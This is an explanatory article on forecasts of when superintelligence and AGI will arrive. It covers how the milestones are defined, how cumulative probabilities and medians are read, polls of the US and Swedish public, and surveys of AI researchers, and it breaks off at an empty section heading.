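# When people expect superintelligence, and why forecasters distrust precise dates

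## What is being predicted when someone gives a date for superintelligence?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly surpass the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Pollsters, AI researchers, professional forecasters and AI companies have tried to estimate when it might arrive. People in the field call these estimates "timelines", and governments and investors use them to judge how soon they need to prepare.

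Suppose a forecaster writes in December 2026, "10 percent by 2028, 50 percent by 2035, 90 percent by 2070." Many real forecasts take this form. It leaves out which event the forecaster means, and the three percentages are easy to misread.

### The milestones

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms human thinking in "virtually all domains of interest". Müller and Bostrom (2016) repeat that definition in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, but they asked experts a somewhat narrower question, about machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) use a much more demanding definition in *From AGI to ASI*. Their superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology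 of 2010, and it should need perhaps a tenth of the time. They fix the year because better tools make people more capable, and people who could build a superintelligence and use it would match any machine. They also exclude systems that excel in only one field, such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. Roughly, it means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as capable humans, but the term has no agreed definition. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions going back to 1997. One, from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Reporters wrote in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had also agreed that OpenAI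 would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind require the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, requires an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all of them. An AI could meet the DeepMind standard years before it met the AI Futures one, and each group would call its own milestone AGI. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), this ambiguity makes it hard to tell how close AGI is.

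Müller and Bostrom coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for their questionnaire because the term AGI would have tied the survey to a particular camp. They defined it as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) kept the name but required unaided machines to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The research group AI Impacts has used this stricter definition in its later surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) uses HLMI to mean "human-level machine intelligence", which only requires machines to beat the median paid worker of 2019 at more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks. Other things being equal, a looser test should produce an earlier date, so a reader comparing two HLMI forecasts has to check which test each one used.

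The AI Impacts surveys also ask about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which engineers could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Since occupations consist of tasks, FAOL and strict HLMI should arrive at about the same time. Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" in both definitions, so the date is when machines could do the work, even if employers still hire people.

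A system that works only through a computer might write software, draft contracts and keep accounts as well as a competent professional, but be unable to control a robot well enough to wire a house. Genewein and colleagues could call it AGI. It would not be HLMI in the strict sense, because it could not do the task of wiring a house, and it would not bring FAOL, because it could not take over the occupation of electrician. Nor would it be a superintelligence, since it only equals the people whose work it does. If the invented forecast of 50 percent by 2035 is about this system, it gives only an upper limit on the probability of superintelligence by then. Anything that counts as a superintelligence could also do what this system does, so the same forecaster cannot consistently give superintelligence more than 50 percent, but might give it 45 percent or 5 percent.

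For this reason the AI Futures Project forecasts each milestone separately. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) has separate forecasts for three milestones: an "automated coder", AI that matches top experts, and superintelligence. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

Forecasters also differ over which stage of a technology their dates refer to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the policy institute RAND, distinguishes when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it is widely used in products and when it measurably affects the economy or national security. Factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across whole industries, although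 software can spread much faster. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

Many forecasts are also conditional. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". The AI Futures Project now assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. A war or a treaty that delayed AI would not prove such forecasts wrong.

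### A spread of probability over years

The percentages in the invented forecast are cumulative probabilities, so each one is the chance that the event has happened by the end of the named year. The 50 percent for 2035 includes the 10 percent for 2028, which leaves 40 percent for the seven years from 2029 to 2035. Another 40 percent falls in the 35 years from 2036 to 2070. The last 10 percent covers every later date and the possibility that the event never happens.

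The cumulative probability can rise or stay level over time but never fall, because whatever has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2031. In the survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, however, 196 of the 2,778 participants gave at least one set of answers in which the probability fell in later years, and the researchers had to discard those answers.

Three points do not settle the whole curve. The table shows one way to fill in the years between them.

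| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 4% |
| 2028 | 6% | 10% |
| 2029 | 7% | 17% |
| 2030 | 8% | 25% |
| 2031 | 7% | 32% |
| 2032 | 6% | 38% |
| 2033 | 5% | 43% |
| 2034 | 4% | 47% |
| 2035 | 3% | 50% |
| 2036–2070 | 40% in all, about 1.1% a year | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | – |

The median year is 2035, when the cumulative probability reaches 50 percent. The forecaster thinks the event is as likely to happen by the end of that year as to happen later or not at all. The most likely single year, called the mode, is 2030, with a probability of 8 percent. Even so, the forecaster is 92 percent sure that the event will not happen in 2030, and gives a 75 percent chance that it will still not have happened when that year ends. The mode is also less secure than the median, because someone could keep all three original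 figures, fill in the gaps differently, and get a mode of 2029 or 2032.

So "2030" and "2035" both summarise the same forecast. A reporter who confused them would announce a five-year delay when the forecaster had changed nothing. Something similar happened to the AI Futures Project, which published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. Newspapers, including the Guardian and the Independent, later compared the group's old most likely year with a date that a new model had produced from median inputs, and reported a delay. The group objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that these were different statistics, and that it had never been confident of 2027.

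The median comes after the mode in this forecast because of its long right-hand tail. A future event cannot happen before today but can happen arbitrarily late, so the probability is concentrated in the near years and thins out over a very long stretch afterwards. Müller and Bostrom encountered this in their data, where extreme answers could fall only on the late side because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 or tick a box marked "never".

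A long tail makes the ordinary average a poor summary. If the 40 percent between 2036 and 2070 centres on 2050 and the last 10 percent centres on 2150, the average date for the whole forecast is about 2050. Moving the centre of the last 10 percent to 2500 raises the average to about 2085 but leaves the median at 2035. If some of that last 10 percent means "never", the forecast has no average date.

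"Median" can also mean the middle answer in a group, which is easy to confuse with the use above. A researcher can ask a hundred respondents for the year by which they see a 50 percent chance, put those years in order, and report the middle one. Grace, Stewart and colleagues instead fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, average the curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50 percent. The two methods can give different years from the same answers.

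### Where the forecasts come from

Forecasts of this kind come from four sources, and they ask different things of the people involved.

Pollsters ask members of the public for a date, often by having them choose from a short list of periods. Respondents need no knowledge of AI and usually give a single answer rather than a spread. Outside ordinary polling, Walsh asked both non-experts and specialists when they expected HLMI (*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, 2017).

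In a survey of AI researchers, people who publish in the field complete three pairs of years and probabilities. Some receive the probabilities (10, 50 and 90 percent) and supply the years, as in the invented forecast. Others receive the years, such as 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supply the probabilities. Either way, their answers are points on a cumulative probability curve. The respondents are experts in AI research but, as Grace, Stewart and colleagues concede, not in forecasting.

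Panels and markets draw on people who make forecasts regularly. On the website Metaculus, users assign probabilities across a range of dates. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) shows the median of the community's combined forecast and the range of years that holds the middle half of its probability. On a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if the event happens, and the price serves as the crowd's probability. On a standing panel, the same members answer new questions over time. One such panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has more than 330 specialists and 60 superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the name first went to the top two percent in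 a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, and the company Good Judgment now certifies others.

Metaculus and the markets need resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether a forecast came true. These reduce disputes over whether AI has reached a milestone, but they also change what is being forecast. The AGI question on Metaculus has four conditions, one of which requires robotic skill, which the computer-only system described above would lack. Yet 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that a system could meet all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs, because none of the conditions covers long independent projects.

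A model calculates a date from estimates about the present and assumptions about growth. Its users choose the inputs, such as how much AI speeds up programmers today and how quickly that speedup is growing, and a computer works out when the total crosses a threshold. Choosing the inputs still takes judgement. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project described his part in the group's 2026 update this way: "I just made guesses about the parameters and then we calculated the results."

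Forecasters from any of these sources can be well or badly calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match outcomes, so that events they give a 90 percent chance happen about nine times in ten. Measuring calibration takes many settled forecasts. If superintelligence arrived in 2045, that alone wouldn't show whether "50 percent by 2035" had been a good estimate. Weather forecasters get a new result every day, but Sarma and colleagues note that AGI forecasters have no record of settled predictions about AGI itself. A good score on elections or wars may or may not carry over to AGI.

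## When does the public expect superintelligence, and what are those answers based on?

The public usually gives early dates when pollsters ask about a named milestone such as "superhuman AI". In several US polls, about half of the respondents expected human-level or superhuman AI within roughly fifteen years, usually sooner than AI researchers did. People are much more cautious when asked about a specific task, such as running a business. On one panel, the public's date for a test of software skill was years later than the experts'.

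### Polls that name a milestone

In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 US adults how likely it was that high-level machine intelligence would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. They described it as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than today's median human, excluding work that law or custom reserves for humans. *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter that the research group GovAI put online, gives the median answers as 54 percent by 2028, 70 percent by 2038 and 88 percent by 2068. Zhang and Dafoe also combined the answers into one curve, using the method that Grace and colleagues had applied to AI researchers in 2016. The public's curve reached 50 percent in 2026 and the researchers' in 2061.

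Respondents with a technical education answered much like the rest for the near future. The 195 people with a degree in computer science or engineering gave medians of 50 percent for 2028 and 70 percent for 2038. They differed from the rest on 2068, giving it only 73 percent.

For *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) surveyed 1,099 US adults between May and July 2023. They did the work for the Sentience Institute, a research group that runs AIMS, a regular survey on attitudes to AI. They left AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence undefined because they wanted reactions to the terms themselves. Respondents wrote in their own guess of how many years each would take. According to the Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, the median guesses were two years for AGI and five years each for human-level AI and superintelligence. That would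 put AGI in mid-2025 and superintelligence in mid-2028.

These medians exclude everyone who said the milestone would never come, so they are earlier than the median for the whole sample. For example, if 20 people in 100 say "never" and the other 80 have a median of five years, only about 40 of the 100 expect the milestone within five years, and the median for all 100 is later than that.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a larger poll in October 2025. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October. Respondents first read long descriptions of two kinds of AI, which appear in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). "Expert-level AI" meant autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks,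 with seven examples, including medical diagnosis and carrying out business plans over several years. "Superhuman AI" would significantly exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. For each kind, respondents could say it was already here, choose one of five periods from the next year or two to more than 20 years away, or answer "never" or "not sure".

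The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 49 percent of respondents expected expert-level AI within two years and 49 percent expected superhuman AI within five. It calls the first group "the majority of those surveyed", but 49 percent is less than a majority. With a margin of error of 2.2 points, the true share among all US adults could be slightly above or below half. If a tenth of the sample had answered "not sure", 49 percent would be a majority of the people with an opinion, but still not of everyone surveyed.

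The institute called superhuman AI "slightly farther off" than expert-level AI, while its pollster, Bryson Gillette, wrote that people thought the timeline for superhuman AI was "much longer". The firm added that few respondents expected expert-level AI to lead quickly to superhuman AI. Respondents held this view even though the description they had read stated that many AI researchers think the step could take months or even weeks.

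*What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports a nationally representative US poll by the firm Public First. Respondents picked the period in which they thought an AI "as smart as a human", either a program or a robot, was likely to be first developed. In May 2024, 55 percent expected it by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56 percent a year earlier. About 28 percent thought it already existed. Around half of the public expected an AI with at least ten times human intelligence by the 2040s. The pollsters gave no test for "ten times", and no accepted scale gives it a definite meaning.

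Newer US polls have focused more on worry and regulation. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. YouGov (2026) came closer to asking about timing. Between 31 March and 2 April, it asked 1,099 US adult citizens from its opt-in panel how likely AI was to become more intelligent than people "eventually". Ten percent said AI already was, 20 percent thought it very likely and 24 percent somewhat likely. Another 27 percent thought it unlikely, and 19 percent were not sure.

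### Walsh's comparison of experts and non-experts

In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh gave specialists and non-specialists the same questionnaire in January and February 2017, so different questions could not explain a gap between their answers. Walsh used Müller and Bostrom's loose definition of HLMI and asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of it. They chose from 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never", and Walsh interpolated between these options to find each group's median.

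| Group | 10 percent chance by | 50 percent chance by | 90 percent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| 200 AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| 548 non-experts | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The non-experts gave dates 22 years earlier than the AI experts did for a 50 percent chance and 49 years earlier for a 90 percent chance. The experts' two latest dates are less reliable than they look, because both fall after 2100, the last year on the list, and so depend on how "after 2100" was converted into a number.

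The specialists were authors at leading AI and robotics conferences, along with some fellows of a robotics society. The non-experts, a less obvious choice to represent the public, had followed a link at the end of an article on The Conversation, a news site where academics write. At least 85 percent had a university degree, 40 percent reported an income of $100,000 or more, and only 29 percent lived in the United States. The article was about a program that had just beaten top poker players, and it also discussed a study of jobs at risk from automation. People who choose to take a survey on AI right after reading such an article may well expect faster progress than others do.

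In 2017, Walsh also asked all three groups which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation within two decades. The non-experts marked 36.5 on average, the AI experts 31.1 and the robotics experts 29.0. The non-experts also gave earlier dates for HLMI than the specialists did. In general, people who marked more occupations gave earlier dates.

### Cautious answers about particular kinds of work

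More recent surveys about particular kinds of work have found different results. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey of Swedish adults, conducted online and on paper between June and October 2024. Of the 4,046 people randomly selected and invited, 1,026 responded. Only 28.4 percent thought AI would ever lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans. Those who did then chose from six periods, ranging from less than one year to more than 20 years, and the paper reports that people placed this milestone more than 20 years away.

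More Swedes, 33.9 percent, expected AI to lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control. These answers do not strictly contradict each other, since a superintelligence that worked only through computers could not wire a house. But it seems more likely that people pictured a robot plumber for one question and a machine from a film for the other, and that few compared the two.

YouGov asked Americans how AI compares with professionals at 22 kinds of work now, and how they expect it to compare in a decade. Each person rated 15 of the 22, chosen at random. The table gives the share who thought AI was, or would be, somewhat or much better than the professionals.

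| Work | Better now | Better in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |

As a group, respondents expected very little change over the next ten years. The largest rise for any of the 22 tasks was nine points, for medical diagnosis, and slightly fewer people expected AI to be the better translator in 2036 than thought it already was.

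This result is hard to reconcile with the poll from six months earlier, in which 49 percent expected superhuman AI within five years. An AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks would have to be better than a professional at running a business. Only 14 percent of YouGov's respondents expected AI to reach that level within ten years. Another 22 percent were not sure, and even if all of them had said "better", the total would be 36 percent. The two firms questioned different people, but sampling error alone cannot explain a gap this large.

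The clearest case of the public expecting AI progress later than experts do comes from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, which also puts some of its questions to members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The question was based on a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR calls the length of the longest tasks a model can complete at a set success rate its "time horizon". The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median answers of 2037 for the public, 2030 for the experts and 2028 for the superforecasters.

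The same groups gave similar forecasts for the near future. The best time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. For the end of 2026, the public expected 3 hours, the experts 3.4 and the superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos, which already exceeded the public's median forecast for December.

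Together, the public's two medians imply an abrupt slowdown. The public expected the doubling from 1.5 to 3 hours to take about eight months. Growth from 3 to 8 hours is about 1.4 doublings, which at the public's dates would last from the end of 2026 until 2037, or more than seven years per doubling. The superforecasters' medians imply about 1.2 further doublings in one or two years. The public's two medians need not come from the same people, so perhaps no single respondent held exactly this view. Still, people seem to have had a current figure to start from and no particular idea of how quickly it was growing.

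### Possible explanations

In their chapter for GovAI, Zhang and Dafoe considered whether the public's 2018 forecasts were so much earlier than researchers' because the researchers had received a stricter definition. They doubted it because they thought the gap too large and had found similar results in a July 2017 pilot study that, they write, used the researchers' definition. But the definition they quote from the pilot describes computer systems with the intelligence "of an average human being", whereas the researchers' version required machines to beat human workers at every task. The pilot's respondents, recruited on Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, gave median probabilities of 44 percent by 2027, 62 percent by 2037 and 83 percent by 2067. These results show that another group of Americans gave early dates for another loose definition, but not how they would have answered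 the strict one.

Undefined terms clearly cause confusion. In the AIMS survey, the median for AGI came three years before the median for human-level AI, although most specialists use the two terms for much the same thing or set AGI higher. Many respondents may have taken "general" to mean AI that is widely used or can do a bit of everything, which would fit the chatbots of 2023. But defining a term does not guarantee a late date. Bryson Gillette gave respondents half a page of description for each milestone, and half the sample still chose early periods. The cautious answers came when people had to think about a kind of work they could picture, such as surgery or driving, or about every kind of job at once. This pattern comes from comparing separate surveys, and an experiment that gave each version of the question to a random half of one sample would test it much better.

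Some of the early answers come from people who think human-level AI already exists. If the 55 percent in the Public First poll include the 28 percent who said this, as they appear to, then 27 percent expected it to arrive between 2024 and the end of the 2030s. That is fewer than four in ten of those who did not think it was already here. The people who think it already exists disagree with prediction markets, which favoured the 2030s, so they should not count towards the rough agreement between the public and the markets that Dupont and colleagues describe.

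Some comparisons between the public and researchers also mix different kinds of answers. A person who has to pick the period in which an AI is "likely" to appear may well pick the most likely period, whereas researchers' headline dates are usually medians. In the previous section's invented forecast, the most likely year was 2030 and the median was 2035, so someone who held that forecast could sincerely answer either "3–5 years" or "6–10 years" in a poll. For the same reason, 49 percent of people choosing "within five years" does not amount to a 49 percent probability. This difference cannot explain the gaps in the 2017 and 2018 surveys, because both the public and the researchers gave probabilities in those.

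The range of the answer scale seems to matter less. The Swedish and US questionnaires both ended at "more than 20 years", but their results were far apart. The order of the questions may matter more. Swedish respondents first had to say whether the technology would arrive at all, and only those who said yes were asked for a date. In the US survey, "never" was the seventh of eight choices, and very few people chose it. Yet when Bryson Gillette asked the same respondents how development would turn out, 23 percent expected that something would prevent superhuman AI, so some of them must have given a date for a machine they did not expect anyone to build. The surveys also differed in country and in how respondents were recruited, so question order is only a plausible cause.

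Whether a survey offers a "don't know" option affects whose views it counts. About a fifth of YouGov's respondents chose that option for most kinds of work. In the 2018 survey, 18 percent chose "I don't know" when Zhang and Dafoe asked whether HLMI would be good or bad for humanity, but the table of forecasts in the GovAI chapter includes all 2,000 respondents at every date. Either people with no view on the consequences of HLMI still had one on its timing, or some of the forecasts came from people with no definite view.

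The make-up of the groups may explain much of the LEAP result. In the same round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how large an effect AI would have on society by 2040, on a ten-level scale where credit cards rank at 7 and electricity at 8. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the average expected level was 7.25 for the public, 7.89 for superforecasters and 8.06 for experts. The public was again the most conservative group, even though this question has nothing to do with software tests. So the 2037 date may have less to do with how concrete the question was than with a general difference in outlook between the panel's specialists and its members of the public. But there is still a gap on named milestones in recent data. The panel's experts put AGI, under a demanding definition, at 2050, twenty years later than the date by which half of the Americans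 in the 2025 poll expected superhuman AI.

### How people arrive at a number

Few respondents know enough about AI to work out a date. Only 32 percent of Americans in the Public First poll were confident they could explain how modern AI models work. Respondents tended to think AI was good at mathematics and bad at sounding sympathetic, which Dupont and colleagues called almost the opposite of the truth about the chatbots of 2024. Over 40 percent thought an AI would need to feel emotions to be as smart as a human. Anyone who believes this and doubts that machines can feel has a reason to answer "never", regardless of what AI can do.

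Expectations vary with knowledge of AI, but the direction depends on whether pollsters test that knowledge or ask people to rate it themselves. Bryson Gillette tested people on 16 things that AI can or cannot do. Among those with high scores, 77 percent expected companies to develop superhuman AI, compared with 54 percent of those with low scores. When people rated their own knowledge, 59 percent of those who called it advanced or expert expected superhuman AI, compared with 70 percent of those who claimed a basic understanding.

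Psychologists have studied how people come up with probabilities, mostly by asking them about health, money, everyday events and general knowledge. Applying their results to AI dates is an inference, though the AI polls contain a few clues.

People often round the probabilities they give in surveys. Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, found that most answers from older Americans were multiples of five, except near 0 and 100. The figures in the 2018 AI survey are probably less precise than they look. Nearly all the medians and quartiles that GovAI reports are 30, 50, 70, 88, 97 or 98 percent, which are the midpoints of bands such as 20–40, 40–60, 60–80, 80–95 and 95–100 percent. If people picked from bands like these, "88 percent by 2068" means something like "likely", and "54 percent by 2028" means little more than "as likely as not".

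People also say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?*, found more answers of 50 than genuine estimates would produce, and argued that many of them expressed uncertainty rather than a probability. Nobody has shown how common this is in AI polls, but it would be especially misleading there. Suppose someone with no opinion answers 50 percent for ten years ahead. The cumulative probability cannot fall, so their answers for 20 and 50 years must be at least as high, and most people will go up to 70 or 90. These answers look like a forecast with a median ten years away, but the same person would have given them for almost any invention. Walsh instead gave respondents the probability and asked for a year, so they could not answer 50 by default. His non-experts still gave early dates, so this habit cannot be the only reason for early forecasts.

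Recent news may also shape the public's answers. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) showed in *Availability* that people judge how common or likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. Someone who has just read that a program beat the best poker players can easily recall an example of AI progress. But the evidence that news changes the public's AI dates is weak. Americans already gave early dates in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Awareness of ChatGPT nearly doubled between the Public First polls of 2023 and 2024, and 51 percent said in 2024 that AI was developing faster than they had expected, but the share expecting human-level AI by the end of the 2030s hardly changed. In March 2026, a slight majority again said the pace was faster than expected (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Over the nine months between the two LEAP rounds, the public's average on the ten-level scale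 rose by only 0.07, compared with 0.20 for the experts and 0.39 for the superforecasters.

Finally, people tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Alpert and Raiffa (1982), in *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors*, asked students for ranges they were 98 percent sure contained the true value of some quantity. About four in ten of the true values fell outside. In Walsh's survey, the gap between the median dates for a 10 percent and a 90 percent chance of HLMI was 34 years for non-experts, 74 for AI experts and 85 for robotics experts. The non-experts were much surer of the timing than the specialists, but we won't know whether their range was too narrow until HLMI arrives or a long time passes without it.

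## When do AI researchers and trained forecasters expect it?

Specialists' forecasts range from 2027 to well past the middle of the century. In surveys since 2012, the year by which AI researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving has ranged from 2040 to 2061. In February 2026, Metaculus users' median forecast for a form of AGI was 2033. In November 2026, some well-known commentators expected superintelligence by 2030. Few surveys have asked when superintelligence itself will arrive, and the groups differ considerably in how much their members already cared about the subject.

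### The survey of 2012–13

Müller and Bostrom wrote to about 550 people in four groups. Two of the groups had attended conferences that the researchers organised or hosted. The first group came from a 2011 meeting in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, where many participants were critical of claims that progress would be easy. The second came from two Oxford conferences on AGI in December 2012, whose participants mostly did technical work and wanted the field to return to the goal of general intelligence. The other two groups were members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and the 100 most cited living authors in AI. The researchers counted 170 answers, with anyone in two groups counted once in each.

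The table gives each group's median year for a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of HLMI, under the survey's loose definition.

| Group | Answers | 10 percent | 50 percent | 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
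| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The overall median is 2040 largely because 72 of the 170 answers came from the AGI conferences. The other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050. With equal numbers from each group, the overall median would probably have been several years later.

Müller and Bostrom then told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions afterwards. The median answers were 10 percent within two years and 75 percent within 30 years. The groups disagreed more about this than they had about HLMI. For the 30-year period, the median was 90 percent among people from the AGI conferences and 50 percent among the most cited authors. The paper's summary that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI therefore fits the first group's answers better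 than the second's.

Two respondents ticked "never" for the 10 percent chance, seven for the 50 percent chance and 28 for the 90 percent chance. Someone who ticked "never" for 90 percent may still have thought HLMI possible, but not 90 percent likely by any date. Müller and Bostrom left all the "never" answers out of their averages. This makes little difference at 50 percent, but at 90 percent it removes a sixth of the sample, all from the late end. If the other 142 people all gave a year, about 71 of them chose 2075 or earlier, which is 42 percent of all 170 respondents. Counting the "never" answers as very late dates would therefore move the median beyond 2075.

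People who think the subject is confused may also have ignored the survey. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI who had given a keynote speech in Thessaloniki, told the researchers, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." To find out whether others like Dreyfus were missing, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random from two of the groups and pressed them by email to respond. Of the three who replied, two were highly cited authors who expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, and the third, from the Thessaloniki conference, put an even chance of HLMI 55 years later than that group's median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected later dates, but the other 25 had not answered either request, so their views are unknown.

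Results from other meetings show that forecasts can depend heavily on who is asked. At a 2006 Dartmouth College conference marking 50 years of AI research, the organisers asked how soon machines could simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 voters, 50 said more than 50 years and another 50 said never, according to unpublished results obtained by Müller and Bostrom. Three years later, 21 people at an AGI conference gave a median date of 2045 for an even chance of AI doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize. The questions differed, though both set a high standard.

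Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom had respondents choose the research approaches most likely to contribute to HLMI, partly to make them think about what building it would involve. Cognitive science came first, with 48 percent. Artificial neural networks, the basis of today's leading systems, got 40 percent, and large datasets got 36 percent. These choices had no relevant correlation with the dates respondents gave, which suggests that few of them had worked out a date from a particular technical route. Müller and Bostrom wrote that they wanted to "gauge the perception" among experts, not to produce well-founded predictions.

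### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has tried harder to reach researchers with no special interest in the future of AI. Katja Grace, who has led all its surveys, explains in *FAQ* that the team writes individually to every author it can find from a set of leading conferences and journals. In 2023 it contacted about 20,000 people and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". It offered payment and sent many reminders, and 15 percent took part, compared with 4 percent in a similar 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues.

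Only about 10 percent of the 2023 respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so they are a very different group from the participants in an AGI conference. Some bias remains, though part of it pushes the results towards later dates. People who had taken their first degree in Asia responded at 84 percent of the usual rate, and those who did respond expected HLMI earlier than others.

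The surveys used nearly the same questions and the strict definition of HLMI, which covers every task. The headline figure is the year in which the combined forecast reaches a 50 percent chance of HLMI.

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

The expected date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, so the expected wait shrank as those six years passed. AI Impacts' *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), a first report that put the year at 2059, described the forecast as "about eight years shorter". If respondents had still expected HLMI in 45 years, their date would have moved to 2067.

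In the next survey, little more than a year later, the date was 13 years earlier, and respondents gave a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2027 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). ChatGPT had come out between the two surveys, in November 2022, and 80,000 Hours takes the shift as a sign that its success surprised AI researchers as much as everyone else. AI Impacts had also widened its invitations from two publication venues to six, so the new respondents could explain some of the change, although it reports that the wider pool gave similar answers on the risk of human extinction.

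A single headline year also hides wide disagreement, with some researchers giving dates in the next few years and others giving dates hundreds of years away. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. When asked about full automation of labour, researchers in the same 2023 survey gave an even chance of it by 2116.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and received answers from 1,580 researchers. Its report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so expected dates seem to have kept moving earlier. AI Impacts' website calls the 2024 survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, but the group's survey the year before had over a thousand more participants. The researchers answered before any of the models of 2025 and 2026 existed, and their views may have changed a great deal since.

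Grace calls the dates rough estimates and sees little reason to think them highly reliable. Grace still thinks they are worth having, because governments already act on guesses about AI, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is in charge.

The strict definition of HLMI also makes these dates a poor guide to superintelligence. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the definition sets a very high bar because it includes physical tasks. Researchers who expect robots to lag behind should give a later date for HLMI than for superintelligence, but the headline year doesn't show how many researchers expect that lag.

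### A panel that answers again and again

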